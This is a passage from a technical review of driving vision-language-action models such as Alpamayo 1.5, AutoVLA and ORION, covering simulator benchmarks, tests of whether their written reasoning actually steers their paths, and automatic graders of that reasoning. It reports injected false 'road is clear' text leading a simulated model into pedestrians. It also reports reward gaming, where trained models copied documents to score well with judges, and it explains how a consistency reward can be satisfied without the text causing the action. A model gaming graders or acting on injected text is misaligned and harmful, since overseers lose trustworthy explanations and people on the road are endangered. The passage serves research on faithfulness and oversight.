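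Other systems have improved by similar amounts through closed-loop training. The method in *RoaD* (2025) fine-tunes a driving model on its own simulated drives, after guiding those drives towards what the human did. It raised the driving score by 41% and cut collisions by 54%. One would expect such gains when a model trained on positions from human driving is then trained to recover from its own mistakes.

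Part of any such gain may come from the model adapting to the simulator, including its rendering flaws and scripted traffic. Gao and colleagues found some evidence against this for their own system, which they trained mostly in AlpaSim. Its score also rose from 0.182 to 0.460 in HUGSIM, a simulator it had not trained in.

### Results from the 2026 benchmarks

NVIDIA invited teams to submit driving models to its *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) for testing on private scenes. The main track used scenes from nine countries. The challenge compares whole systems, which differ in size, cameras, training and control software, so a system's rank is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning by itself.

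Gao and colleagues' system came third, ahead of most entries based on large pretrained models. It adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, writes no text, and produces a plan in 42 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from one of the challenge's organisers, presents an even smaller model. It has 68 million parameters, about 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1, and trains in under a day on eight processors. It ranks ahead of both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim.

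These results show that a model can drive well in AlpaSim without writing reasons. But both small systems had practised in the simulator, so the results don't show that written reasons are useless. Gao and colleagues tested several published models on 433 AlpaSim scenes and in HUGSIM and Odyssey, two other simulators that use reconstructed streets. The table also gives scores on NAVSIM, which tests planning on recorded drives. WA-JEPA is based on a world model, and py123d_garage is KE:SAI's model.

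| Model | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| openpilot, unmodified | 80.5 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.7 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |

AutoVLA is the only model in the table designed to reason in words. It scores slightly higher than Lao Siji on recorded drives, but in AlpaSim it failed 299 of the 433 scenes outright. These failures are weak evidence against reasoning, because *LaWanle* found that the released AutoVLA never reasoned when tested on other benchmarks. Gao and colleagues also caution that the scores of models new to the simulator depend as much on its unfamiliar images and conditions as on the models' planning. Rankings also differ between simulators. AutoVLA scores higher than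 UniAD in AlpaSim and Odyssey but lower in HUGSIM.

Software outside the neural network can affect driving results more than changes to the network's training. Lao Siji has a rule that limits its speed according to the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead. When Gao and colleagues removed the rule, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 scenes to 76. With all the training changes they tested, the number stayed between 12 and 18. Lu and colleagues cite a similar result for VaVAM, a model based on video prediction, which scored 11.0% with the challenge's controller and 31.4% with a simpler one. Someone comparing two models with different controllers could easily mistake such an effect for a benefit of reasoning.

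The matched models in the TacitVLA study share a controller, so their results are a much better guide to the effect of written reasoning than the rankings are. Training on reasoning traces raised the scene score, but reading the traces did not.

Bench2Drive is another widely used closed-loop benchmark. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that it runs in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine, and that its other vehicles react to the car. A model could therefore gain from correctly reasoning that a driver will yield, which AlpaSim can't test because its traffic is replayed. However, Bench2Drive's images look less like a real street. *Alpamayo-R1* credits a 2025 model called SimLingo with the best results on Bench2Drive at the time, and groups it with models that mostly react without explicit reasoning. So a model can lead on Bench2Drive, as on AlpaSim, without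 writing out its reasons.

### Checking a simulator against real drives

The simplest way to check a simulator is to send the simulated car along the path the human drove. If the human drove safely, the simulator should report no violations. The organisers of the AlpaSim challenge found scenes that failed this check and corrected them. They later found that the scorer was wrongly failing cars for leaving the route corridor, and had to re-evaluate all official results. On the track that used nuPlan data, the scorer did not check for off-road driving at first.

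Developers can also check whether the simulator's rendering affects the driving. They give the model the original camera frames and the rendered frames from the same positions, then compare its planned paths. This works only along the recorded route, where real frames exist.

When the car leaves the route, researchers can compare one renderer with another. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) does this with Alpamayo 1.5 driving. The researchers replaced AlpaSim's usual renderer with a world model that generates the camera images, and kept the traffic, vehicle physics and starting positions the same, so any difference in the results comes from the images. But two renderers could produce the same results even if neither shows accurately how a real street looks.

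The most demanding check of a simulator is to run the same driving software on a road or test track and in a simulated reconstruction of the same place. The simulator should predict where the real car brakes hard, drifts out of its lane or needs a human to step in. For a study of reasoning, it should also predict the difference between two models, because a simulator could get the average collision rate right and still rank the models wrongly. Overstating every collision rate by half would not change the ranking.

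### What a convincing study would include

A convincing study would start with matched models, like those of Lu and colleagues, and train each version several times. Gao and colleagues did three final training runs and set the smallest difference they would count. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.034 for a single run and 0.020 for the average of three.

To test whether written reasoning makes driving safer, someone other than the developer would choose the scenes and keep them private until the models were final. Researchers would need a few hundred scenes to detect a change in off-road driving and several thousand to detect a change in collisions. Every version of the model would drive the same scenes with the same controller, and the researchers would publish the result for each scene so that others could count the scenes where the versions' results differed. The other vehicles would react,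 the scorer would check traffic lights, and the simulated clock would keep running while the model wrote. The researchers would then repeat the study in a second simulator, because rankings often change between simulators.

Such a study could show whether reasoning makes driving safer, but a good driving score doesn't show that words affect what the car does. A study by You and colleagues tested whether passengers' instructions do, by running each scene twice from the same starting point and changing only the request. The passenger might ask the car to turn left in one run and to go straight on in the other, with both manoeuvres safe and possible. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the reference path in the reconstructed scenes, but it never completed both requests in any pair of runs.

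## Does the path change when the reasoning is changed?

Researchers test whether the model's own reasoning, as opposed to a passenger's request, affects its path by overwriting the reasoning before the model plans, then checking whether the path changes to match.

### Defining faithfulness by intervention

Comparing a model's text with its path can't show whether the text affects the path, because the scene influences both. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs in eight ways on 1,996 clips. The path moved 5.3 times as far when the written explanation also changed as when it stayed the same. The new explanation may have moved the path, or strong disturbances may have changed both while weak ones changed neither.

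Foutter and colleagues therefore define faithfulness by what happens when someone changes the trace. For a trace z that consists of a single decision, their definition comes down to

p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

As before, a is the trajectory and o is what the model observes. do(z = z′) means an experimenter has replaced the model's trace with new text, z′. The left-hand side is the probability of each path after the replacement, with the images unchanged. The right-hand side doesn't contain o, so in a model that meets this definition the images can affect the path only through the text. If a trace has several stages, such as a scene description, a justification and a meta-action, the experimenter overwrites one stage, the model writes the later ones again, and the path has to follow from those.

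Alpamayo's action expert also reads the images, as Kim and colleagues describe, so nothing in its design guarantees this. A looser standard requires only the choice of manoeuvre, m, to follow the text:

p(m | do(z = z′), o) ≈ p(m | z′)

An experiment that overwrites the text needs controls. Inserting text into a network might change the path by itself, so researchers first reinsert the model's own text and check that the path stays the same. Any rewording might also change the path, so they need to test a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

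Even with these controls, the model may treat overwritten text differently from its own, because the new text no longer matches the images and the training data contained few such mismatches. These mismatches are still worth studying for safety, because a model also creates one when it writes about a pedestrian who isn't there.

### Five edits and a paraphrase

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They kept each model and scene fixed and changed only the text, whereas the DriveMind study by Song and colleagues had compared separately trained models.

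AutoVLA and ORION were tested on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset that adds language labels to nuScenes. AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models were tested on 349 real driving events from an NVIDIA dataset. The tests used five kinds of edit to the reasoning.

| Edit | What the researchers did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removed the text | An empty space |
| Filler | Replaced the text with meaningless tokens of the same length | Dots and line breaks |
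| Swap | Inserted a decision from another scene | "Slow down" for speed bumps becomes "accelerate" to follow a vehicle |
| Mistake | Had a language model rewrite the decision | "Nudge left" becomes "nudge right", and the truck changes sides too |
| Negate | Contradicted the decision with a fixed template | A stop for a pedestrian becomes a clear road |

Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler tests whether the model needs any text. The other edits change the text's meaning. A second language model classified each decision by speed and direction so the researchers could make each new decision differ from the old one in at least one of the two.

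The researchers also had a language model paraphrase each trace without changing its meaning. They then calculated the effect of an edit as

Δ = D(a_edit, a_own) − D(a_paraphrase, a_own)

D is the average distance between two paths from the same model, so it doesn't measure how close either path is to the recorded drive. If a false decision moves the path by 0.8 metres and a harmless rewording moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.5 metres.

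The subtraction is approximate because D measures how far a path moved but not in which direction. If rewording shifts a path 0.3 metres sideways and the false meaning shifts it 0.6 metres forwards, the combined shift is 0.67 metres. Subtracting the 0.3 metres for rewording leaves only 0.37 metres for the meaning, rather than 0.6.

Finally, the researchers compared each effect with how far the same model's path moved when they blanked its cameras. Blanking moved the paths 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, depending on the model and dataset.

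They also considered three other models but couldn't test them this way. In one of these, OmniDrive, the planner doesn't receive the reasoning, so the text can't affect the path.

### Missing words and false words

The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of the response to blanked cameras.

| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
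| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA data | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA's and ORION's paths changed more when text was missing than when the meaning was changed. When the researchers rewrote ORION's decision, its path moved no more than it did after a rewording that kept the meaning.

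AutoVLA writes its action tokens directly after its reasoning, so leaving the reasoning empty may change the path because the input is unfamiliar. Rewriting the decision changed the path less, but still changed it. *LaWanle* found that the released AutoVLA never reasoned on three other benchmarks, so how much reasoning it writes may also depend on how researchers prompt it.

Alpamayo-R1's path changed clearly when its decisions were rewritten, but hardly at all when they were swapped or negated. The path of Alpamayo 1.5, the version with added reinforcement learning, changed in all three cases.

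Alpamayo 1.5 planned much the same path without its reasoning, and deleting the reasoning moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. False reasoning, however, could move the path. This is probably because the camera images usually lead to the same decision as the reasoning, so the planner can do without the reasoning, but reasoning that conflicts with the images can still change the path. Wagner and colleagues similarly found that hiding the reasoning from the trajectory decoder didn't make the paths worse.

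Manalu and colleagues regard even the largest effect of changed meaning, 19%, as a sign of weak coupling. But that figure is relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, which removes the whole road from view, while a rewritten sentence may require only a small change of position. The 19% corresponds to a shift of 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end of the path. Changing a left nudge of about a metre into a right nudge requires a shift of two or three metres, so 2.1 metres could be most of the change the new text required.

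A better test would compare how far the path moved with how far it would have moved if the model had followed the new text. The researchers would also need to report the direction of the shift, because a two-metre shift the wrong way counts the same in their table as one the right way.

### Taking objects out of the picture and putting them in

Manalu and colleagues also changed the images and let the models write new reasoning. In every camera frame, they outlined the object that each model had named as important, such as a stopped truck. They then used image-editing software to replace it with a plausible background and remove its shadow and reflections. They discarded images that still showed some trace of the object, such as the red glare of a missing vehicle's tail lights. This left 157 edited cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

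None of the models kept citing an object after the researchers removed it, which shows that they weren't just reciting stock phrases about trucks and pedestrians. Their paths were less reliable. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. One example doesn't show how common such failures are.

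Foutter and colleagues did the reverse and used an image generator to add hazards to 66 scenes, including fires on the road, oncoming vehicles in the car's lane and falling cyclists. Another AI model, Gemini, judged the responses. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its path was appropriate in 15.4%. Both were appropriate and consistent with each other in only 4.6% of cases, or about three scenes. These results show that a suitable path often came without a suitable explanation, and vice versa. They don't measure how well the model would handle a real fire, because it had never trained on AI-generated pictures.

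Editing the image tests whether the explanation depends on the scene, which overwriting the explanation can't test. But editing the image doesn't isolate the explanation's effect on the path.

### Left, right and a bend in the road

The KAIST researchers also checked whether the models' unedited text matched their paths. For every scene in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, they looked at which side of the starting direction the path ended on.

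| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA data | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

On these figures, Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction matches the side on which the path ends no more often than chance. However, that side is a poor test of a small movement within a lane.

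*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example from the same model, Alpamayo 1.5, in which the path matched the written reasoning but the KAIST test would count it as a contradiction. The reasoning was to nudge left because a bin was sticking out into the car's lane. The road bent to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's starting direction. Measured from the centre of the lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left.

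Even a very slight bend can cause this problem. If a car travels a distance s round a bend of radius R, the bend shifts the end of its path sideways by about

y = s² / 2R

At 36 km/h, the car covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo path. A bend with a radius of about 1.4 kilometres, which looks almost straight, shifts the endpoint sideways by 1.5 metres, enough to cancel the leftward nudge in the example. If most of the tested roads bent at least this much, and left and right bends were equally common, the score would be close to 50% even if the model carried out every nudge correctly.

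AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of its stated directions were turns at junctions, where the endpoint test works well. The difference between 93% and 46% may therefore reflect the kinds of manoeuvre described as well as whether the paths matched the descriptions.

Bends don't fully explain the 0.01-metre gap between Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths, though. Left and right bends should roughly cancel out, leaving the "left" paths further to the left by the size of the nudges. The gap could disappear if the car often finished its nudge and returned to the centre of the lane within 6.4 seconds. It would also disappear if the text didn't affect the path. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure each path from the centre of its lane.

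Yu and colleagues did compare text and paths with the road layout in view. They examined 100 of Alpamayo 1.5's traces that were accurate, safe and coherent, and judged that the path matched the text in 74. Their sample also included decisions to follow another car or stay in lane, which may be easier to carry out than a nudge, so the 74% is compatible with the 46%. But the result makes it less likely that the model's text and path are unrelated.

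### What the models wrote in CARLA

Uber's *VLADriveBench* tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. Each scene had clear weather, no background traffic and one relevant feature (a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign). Three language models labelled the traces by majority vote. A person who labelled 200 of the traces almost always agreed with the majority vote.

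| Measure | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a stopped car in its lane, 10–20 m away | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mentions a pedestrian in its lane, 10–20 m away | 25% | 75% | 76% |
| Gives the right colour when it mentions a red light less than 10 m away | 54% | 72% | 87% |
| Invents something in the pedestrian scene, 10–20 m away | 60% | 20% | 18% |
| Contradicts itself within one trace | 14.3% | under 0.2% | under 0.2% |

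All three models reliably mentioned a car that blocked the road. ORION often didn't mention a pedestrian standing in its lane until the pedestrian was within 10 metres. When it mentioned a red light at close range, it called the light green nearly half the time. Its 60% rate of invented objects excludes a phantom car 30 metres ahead that it was known to report.

A high mention rate isn't always better. When a stopped car was 10 to 20 metres away in the next lane, ORION mentioned it 100% of the time and Alpamayo 1.5 did so 72% of the time. Uber's researchers think the Alpamayo models were leaving out a car that no longer affected the decision. But these models also sometimes made up behaviour for a parked car, such as describing a white sedan as overtaking.

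The researchers then compared the speed change described in each trace with the speed the model commanded. They labelled each as accelerating, maintaining speed or slowing down, and allowed more than one label when the wording or the command was ambiguous. They counted the trace and the command as agreeing if the two shared a label.

ORION's text and actions agreed in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreed only 47% of the time when it was within 10 metres of a crossing pedestrian, and 13% of the time when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. The researchers found that the Alpamayo models braked early and were already moving very slowly while still writing that the car should slow down. The agreement rate alone would make this caution look like a failure to follow the text.

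### Shuffled words and an absent car

*VLADriveBench* next replaced the models' text. When the researchers put each model's own text back through the same procedure, the path didn't change, except for differences of under 2 millimetres for ORION, probably from rounding in the graphics processor.

ORION writes a scene description, a list of important objects and a driving decision. The researchers took a trace that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it at every step on an empty city street. The inserted trace shortened the distance that the model planned to cover in three seconds at 82% of the steps, by 0.44 metres on average.

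The trace's meaning does not seem to explain this effect. The trace described a clear road with a distant car and recommended keeping speed. When the researchers shuffled its words at random, destroying the meaning, the planned distance fell by almost exactly as much, 0.43 metres. Replacing all the text with repetitions of "depicts", a word ORION used in every trace on that street, nearly doubled the reduction to 0.85 metres.

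ORION planned to travel about 0.2 metres further when the inserted text mentioned a pedestrian, an animal or a red light and included an instruction to stop. When it drove with this text, its average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. The text therefore affected ORION's path, but not through its meaning. ORION had trained in the CARLA simulator, so unfamiliar images can't explain the result.

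ORION's text and actions probably agree so well because both respond to the same images. A monitor that checked only whether they agreed would rate ORION above Alpamayo 1.5, although ORION's explanations affect its driving less.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its reasoning. The researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning on the empty street and measured how far ahead the model planned to be after two seconds. A sentence about accelerating on a clear road added 0.08 metres. Sentences about stopping for an imaginary pedestrian or car subtracted 0.35 and 0.39 metres respectively. These shifts went in the directions described, so they are better evidence of faithfulness than the distances from the KAIST study.

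The effect grew when the model drove with the false text. When the text described an imaginary car, the model had driven 2.1 metres less than normal after 2 seconds, 10.2 metres less after 4 seconds and 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0 metres). Between 4 and 5.9 seconds, it drove on average about 5 metres per second slower than normal. The text about accelerating made no clear difference to the distance driven.

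Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same directions, but its planned distance fell by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres when it received the stopping text. The researchers credit the stronger link in Alpamayo 1.5 to reinforcement learning, which rewarded agreement between text and action. They also note that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

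Errors in Alpamayo 1.5's own reasoning also affected its driving. On an empty suburban road, it wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced this text with the sentence about accelerating, it finished the route every time.

### When the text denies a real obstacle

In Uber's most worrying experiment, researchers put an obstacle in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text that falsely described the road as clear and instructed Alpamayo 1.5 to accelerate. When the model wrote its own text, it had stopped for the obstacle in every trial.

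| Obstacle | Trials in which the false text overrode the model's stopping |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

In seven of the eight trials with a pedestrian, the false text made the model hit someone it would otherwise have stopped for. The text had no effect when a car filled the lane. *VLADriveBench* attributes the difference to how much the obstacle stands out in the images, since an obvious obstacle can outweigh the text and a small or marginal one may not.

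Four trials per obstacle are too few to estimate a crash rate. They are also too few to show that moving the pedestrian to the centre helped, since the move changed only one outcome. The difference between four crashes and none is harder to attribute to chance. If the text affected both kinds of obstacle equally, all four crashes in the eight trials would involve the same kind about 3% of the time. The trials don't show whether size, distance or contrast caused the difference.

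The researchers wrote the false text themselves and repeated it at every step. A model's own error might last only a moment before a new image corrected it. But if a model failed to detect a pedestrian near the kerb, it could keep writing that the road was clear, and the results suggest that this text might suppress any weaker response the images still produced.

### Why the studies describe Alpamayo 1.5 differently

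Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action in these models weak, while *VLADriveBench* calls Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning strongly causal. Their measurements are closer than the wording suggests.

The KAIST researchers used real driving video, similar to what the Alpamayo models had trained on. Uber's researchers used CARLA's computer-generated streets, which were unfamiliar to both Alpamayo models, so the planner probably relied less on the images and more on the text. They therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit, though they expect the effects to go in the same direction on real roads.

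They also measured over different periods. A car braking at about 0.2 metres per second squared would lose the extra 0.39 metres in two seconds and about 4 metres in 6.4 seconds. In the KAIST study, false decisions moved the end of a 6.4-second path by about 2 metres. By this rough comparison, the effect on a single plan was about twice as large in CARLA as on real video, which is consistent with Uber's warning.

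The 20.1 metres came from driving with the false text inserted again for every new plan. The car slowed a little, made its next plan from the lower speed and slowed again. This effect couldn't build up in KAIST's experiments because the models never drove. KAIST's figures also look small because they were divided by the response to blanked cameras, while Uber's 20.1 metres was not.

*CausalDriveBench* seems to contradict both studies. It replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text that called for incompatible actions, and the path didn't change, even when different parts of the model's input were hidden. But the test used a single scene. *VLADriveBench* also found no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, so testing one scene can easily make it look as if the text never affects the path. *CausalDriveBench* presents its result only as proof that the path can stay the same when the reasoning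 changes.

The experiments indicate that Alpamayo 1.5's text can change its path in the intended direction, but that the images often limit or override the text. How often this happens on ordinary roads is still unknown, because no one has repeated Uber's driving experiments with realistic images.

### How much the text should control

*VLADriveBench* describes a dilemma in designing such a model. Engineers can learn from the text why the car acted only if the text influences the driving, but then a false sentence can cause a crash.

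On real video, Alpamayo 1.5 planned about the same path without the written reasoning, so it didn't need the text to produce the path. Yet false reasoning could change the path, and in the CARLA simulator it led the model to drive into pedestrians. An engineer investigating a crash couldn't tell from the log alone whether the written reason had caused the car to brake.

One argument for giving the text more control is that the text may be safer than the path. Yu and colleagues examined 150 pairs of traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. Seven traces recommended an unsafe manoeuvre, while 17 paths were unsafe. If the model had always carried out its written decision competently, it might have avoided some of them.

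But a safe instruction can still lead to a dangerous path if the model misjudges a distance. A third of the 150 traces were unreliable, usually because they described something the images didn't support. Many of those errors were harmless in the scenes where they occurred, but similar errors could cause a collision elsewhere. Yu and colleagues chose the pairs for variety, so the counts don't give rates for everyday driving.

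How much the text should control the path also depends on the kind of mistake. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear, the car can hit someone, which is worse than braking unnecessarily because the text mentions a pedestrian who isn't there. A designer might therefore let the text make the car more cautious but never let it cancel braking based on the images. That rule would have guarded against the pedestrian collisions in CARLA, provided the software could work out what the model would have done without the text. Alpamayo's design allows this, since the action expert can calculate a path with the trace's entries removed from the cache.

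Such a rule would make the text a less complete explanation, because the car would sometimes brake for reasons the model hadn't written down. It also wouldn't have helped on the suburban road, where imaginary speed bumps and animals left Alpamayo 1.5 stuck until the researchers replaced its text.

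## Grading explanations and training models to act on them

Overwriting a model's reasoning can show whether the text affects the path, but it requires control of the model's internals and many extra runs. Foutter and colleagues consider this method generally impractical as a direct training target. Most developers instead grade the text a model writes on its own, then use the grades in training.

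A grade's meaning depends on what the grader compares. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) uses a "Faithfulness-Step" score, in which GPT-4o mini rates from 1 to 10 how well a model's reasoning matches steps a person wrote. A model could score 10 even if its reasoning had no effect on its answer.

### Questions a grader can answer

People can grade traces directly. In the study by Yu and colleagues, two of the researchers graded Alpamayo 1.5's traces using the camera frames and the video up to the moment of planning. This is slow, and a developer may want grades for thousands of traces after each change to a model.

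Older automatic measures compare the wording of two texts, so they score "stop because the light is red" as close to "go because the light isn't red". *Alpamayo-R1* dismisses such measures as too shallow to test causal reasoning.

Language models can compare meanings, but they make mistakes, especially about chains of causes. The true-or-false questions that GPT-5 answered about NVIDIA's dataset were meant to limit these mistakes by covering the decision, the causes and the link between them separately. Suppose a label says that the car slowed because the van ahead was braking. The decision is wrong if the car kept its speed. The cause is wrong if the van wasn't braking. The link is wrong if the van was braking in a turning lane that the car had no need to enter.

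GPT-5's 92% agreement with people applies only to labels in the dataset. NVIDIA's researchers don't report how often people agreed with the separate critic that graded the model's own traces during reinforcement learning. They argue that a large reasoning model can judge driving explanations reliably even if it writes them badly, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. This argument is more convincing when the critic is checking whether two sentences contradict each other than when it must first recognise a faint shape at the roadside.

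An agreement rate also depends on how varied the answers are. If two graders each mark 90% of statements as true, they will agree 82% of the time even if they answer at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. With 92% agreement, κ would be 0.56 if 90% of the answers were true and 0.84 if half were. *Alpamayo-R1* reports only the 92% agreement, which is compatible with either value.

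Using two automatic graders guards against the quirks of one, though both could still make the same mistakes. *CausalDriveBench* had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 4o grade the reasoning of 13 models from 0 to 2, and its main findings held with either grader. ORION answered 57% of the questions correctly, above the average of 53%, but its reasoning got the lowest grade, 0.19.

### AlpaJudge

In November 2026, NVIDIA described AlpaJudge, a model it had calibrated against human judgements to grade reasoning traces. NVIDIA uses it to evaluate models, choose training data and supply rewards. Only one of its two versions needs a reference explanation.

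According to 雷峰网 (Leiphone), the reference-based version receives a question, the reference explanation and the model's explanation, but no images. It can check whether the two explanations agree. But if the reference leaves out a cyclist, it can't determine that a model explanation mentioning the cyclist is better.

The reference-free version receives the trace, images from the two front cameras, and the car's meta-actions before and after that moment. It scores how well the trace matches the action, whether the described behaviour is safe, whether the images support the trace, whether anything important is missing, and whether the causes make sense. The first two scores make up 60% of the total, so a trace could get more than half marks for naming the right manoeuvre even if it gives the wrong reason.

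This version can't check a claim about a motorcycle coming up from behind, although Alpamayo 2 Edge receives side and rear images. It also needs data on what the car did next, so it can't monitor a car while it is driving.

NVIDIA also used the scores to select training examples. Traces with middling scores made up 27% of the original data and 81% of the selection. Models usually have more to learn from these examples. A low score can mean either a difficult scene or a bad label. Leiphone notes that people still need to review those cases.

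The best evidence for calibrating a grader comes from an experiment on Alpamayo 2 Super. Training with AlpaJudge as the reward raised the automatic score by 10.2% and human ratings by 11.4%. A baseline reward raised the automatic score more, by 13.4%, but raised human ratings by only 1.8%, so a developer who looked only at the automatic score would have wrongly chosen the baseline.

The same thing happens outside driving. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models that answer questions from supplied documents, using easily computed stand-ins for the criteria that automatic judges score. Many of the trained models copied passages from the documents instead of answering. On one set of medical questions, their average accuracy was 21%, against 51% for the original model, although a judge without a reference answer would have rated the copied text as highly faithful.

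Calibrating a grader against human judgments makes it better at recognising a good explanation, but people can't observe the model's reasons either. Suppose a car stops at a junction where the light is red and the van ahead is braking. The reason given in the trace is the red light. A grader with the text and images can confirm that the light is red and that a red light is a reason to stop, but it can't determine whether the model responded to the light or to the van.

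### Three rewards, added one at a time

NVIDIA's researchers tested the effect of training a model on such grades. They started with a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo-R1 that had learned only by imitation, then trained three more versions with different combinations of rewards. The table gives their results for each version's most likely output. The agreement score is the average consistency reward, so 1 would mean that every path matched its text.

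| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Text and path agree | ADE | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the reasoning alone produced much better grades, but the text and path agreed less often because the critic never receives the path. Suppose the imitation-only model missed some roadworks, wrote "keep lane" and kept its lane. Its text and path agreed, but both were wrong. After training, the model might correctly write "nudge right to avoid the barriers" but still plan to go straight on, so its improved text would no longer match its path.

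Adding the consistency reward raised agreement to 0.85 and cut the path error by about 12% compared with the reasoning reward alone. The text had already moved closer to the labelled decisions, so matching the path to the text would also bring the path closer to the recorded drive. The lower error is some evidence that the better reasoning became useful for planning. However, a car can do exactly what its text says and still pass too close to someone, and close encounters rose slightly, from 5.8% to 6.2%.

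The safety reward, which penalises dangerous or physically implausible paths, reduced close encounters the most, from 6.2% to 3.7%. The reasoning grade and the agreement score fell slightly. The researchers didn't report a version trained with the safety reward alone, so it's unclear whether the other two rewards contributed to the 3.7% result.

The critic that supplied the reasoning reward also graded the results. People might therefore barely notice some of the rise from 3.1 to 4.5, as happened with the baseline reward's gain in the AlpaJudge experiment. The researchers tested these versions on their labelled dataset of recorded drives and give no error ranges.

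### How a model can satisfy the consistency reward

The consistency reward checks whether the planned path matches the speed and steering in the explanation, but not whether the explanation gives the right cause. If the planned path slowed down, "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the billboard" would get the same score, so the reasoning reward has to penalize the wrong cause.

Nor does the consistency reward require the path to depend on the text. Suppose that, in one scene, a model writes "yield" in 70% of its attempts and "go" in 30%. It chooses its paths in the same proportions, but independently of the text. The text and path will then agree in

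0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

of the attempts. Training could raise this to 1 by making the path follow whatever the text says. It could also raise it to 1 by making the model write "yield" every time and yield every time, with both outputs coming straight from the images. The reward is the same in both cases, and only the first makes the text a cause of the path.

When a model's decisions vary between attempts, a natural way to make the path match the text is to let the path depend on the text. The reward may therefore strengthen the text's causal effect on the path, although it doesn't require one. That would fit the CARLA results, where false text had a stronger effect on Alpamayo 1.5 than on Alpamayo-R1. If the images already determine the decision, the reward does little to make the model use the text.

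A developer could train a model to act on its written reasoning by inserting "go" into the reasoning and rewarding the model when the car goes. But in a scene with a pedestrian in the road, this would train the model to follow a dangerous instruction.

### Better paths without better explanations

Foutter and colleagues looked for signs that reinforcement learning improves reasoning and driving together. An annotator compared the explanations an Alpamayo model wrote before and after this training for 200 samples from a public NVIDIA dataset, judging whether they differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers measured which version's path was closer to the recorded one, both sideways and along the road.

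If better reasoning had produced the better paths, the paths should have improved mostly in scenes where the explanation improved. Sideways error did fall most reliably in those scenes, but it also often fell where both explanations were equally wrong about the scene, and sometimes where the earlier explanation was better. When the two explanations were of similar quality, error along the road fell about as often whether or not they fitted the scene.

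The researchers describe the link as "weak and inconclusive". They divided 200 samples among six categories, an average of 33 each. A win rate from 33 samples has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The comparison also doesn't directly measure whether either model used its text. It does show that a developer can't treat a better path as evidence of a better explanation.

### The five checks in Pinocchio

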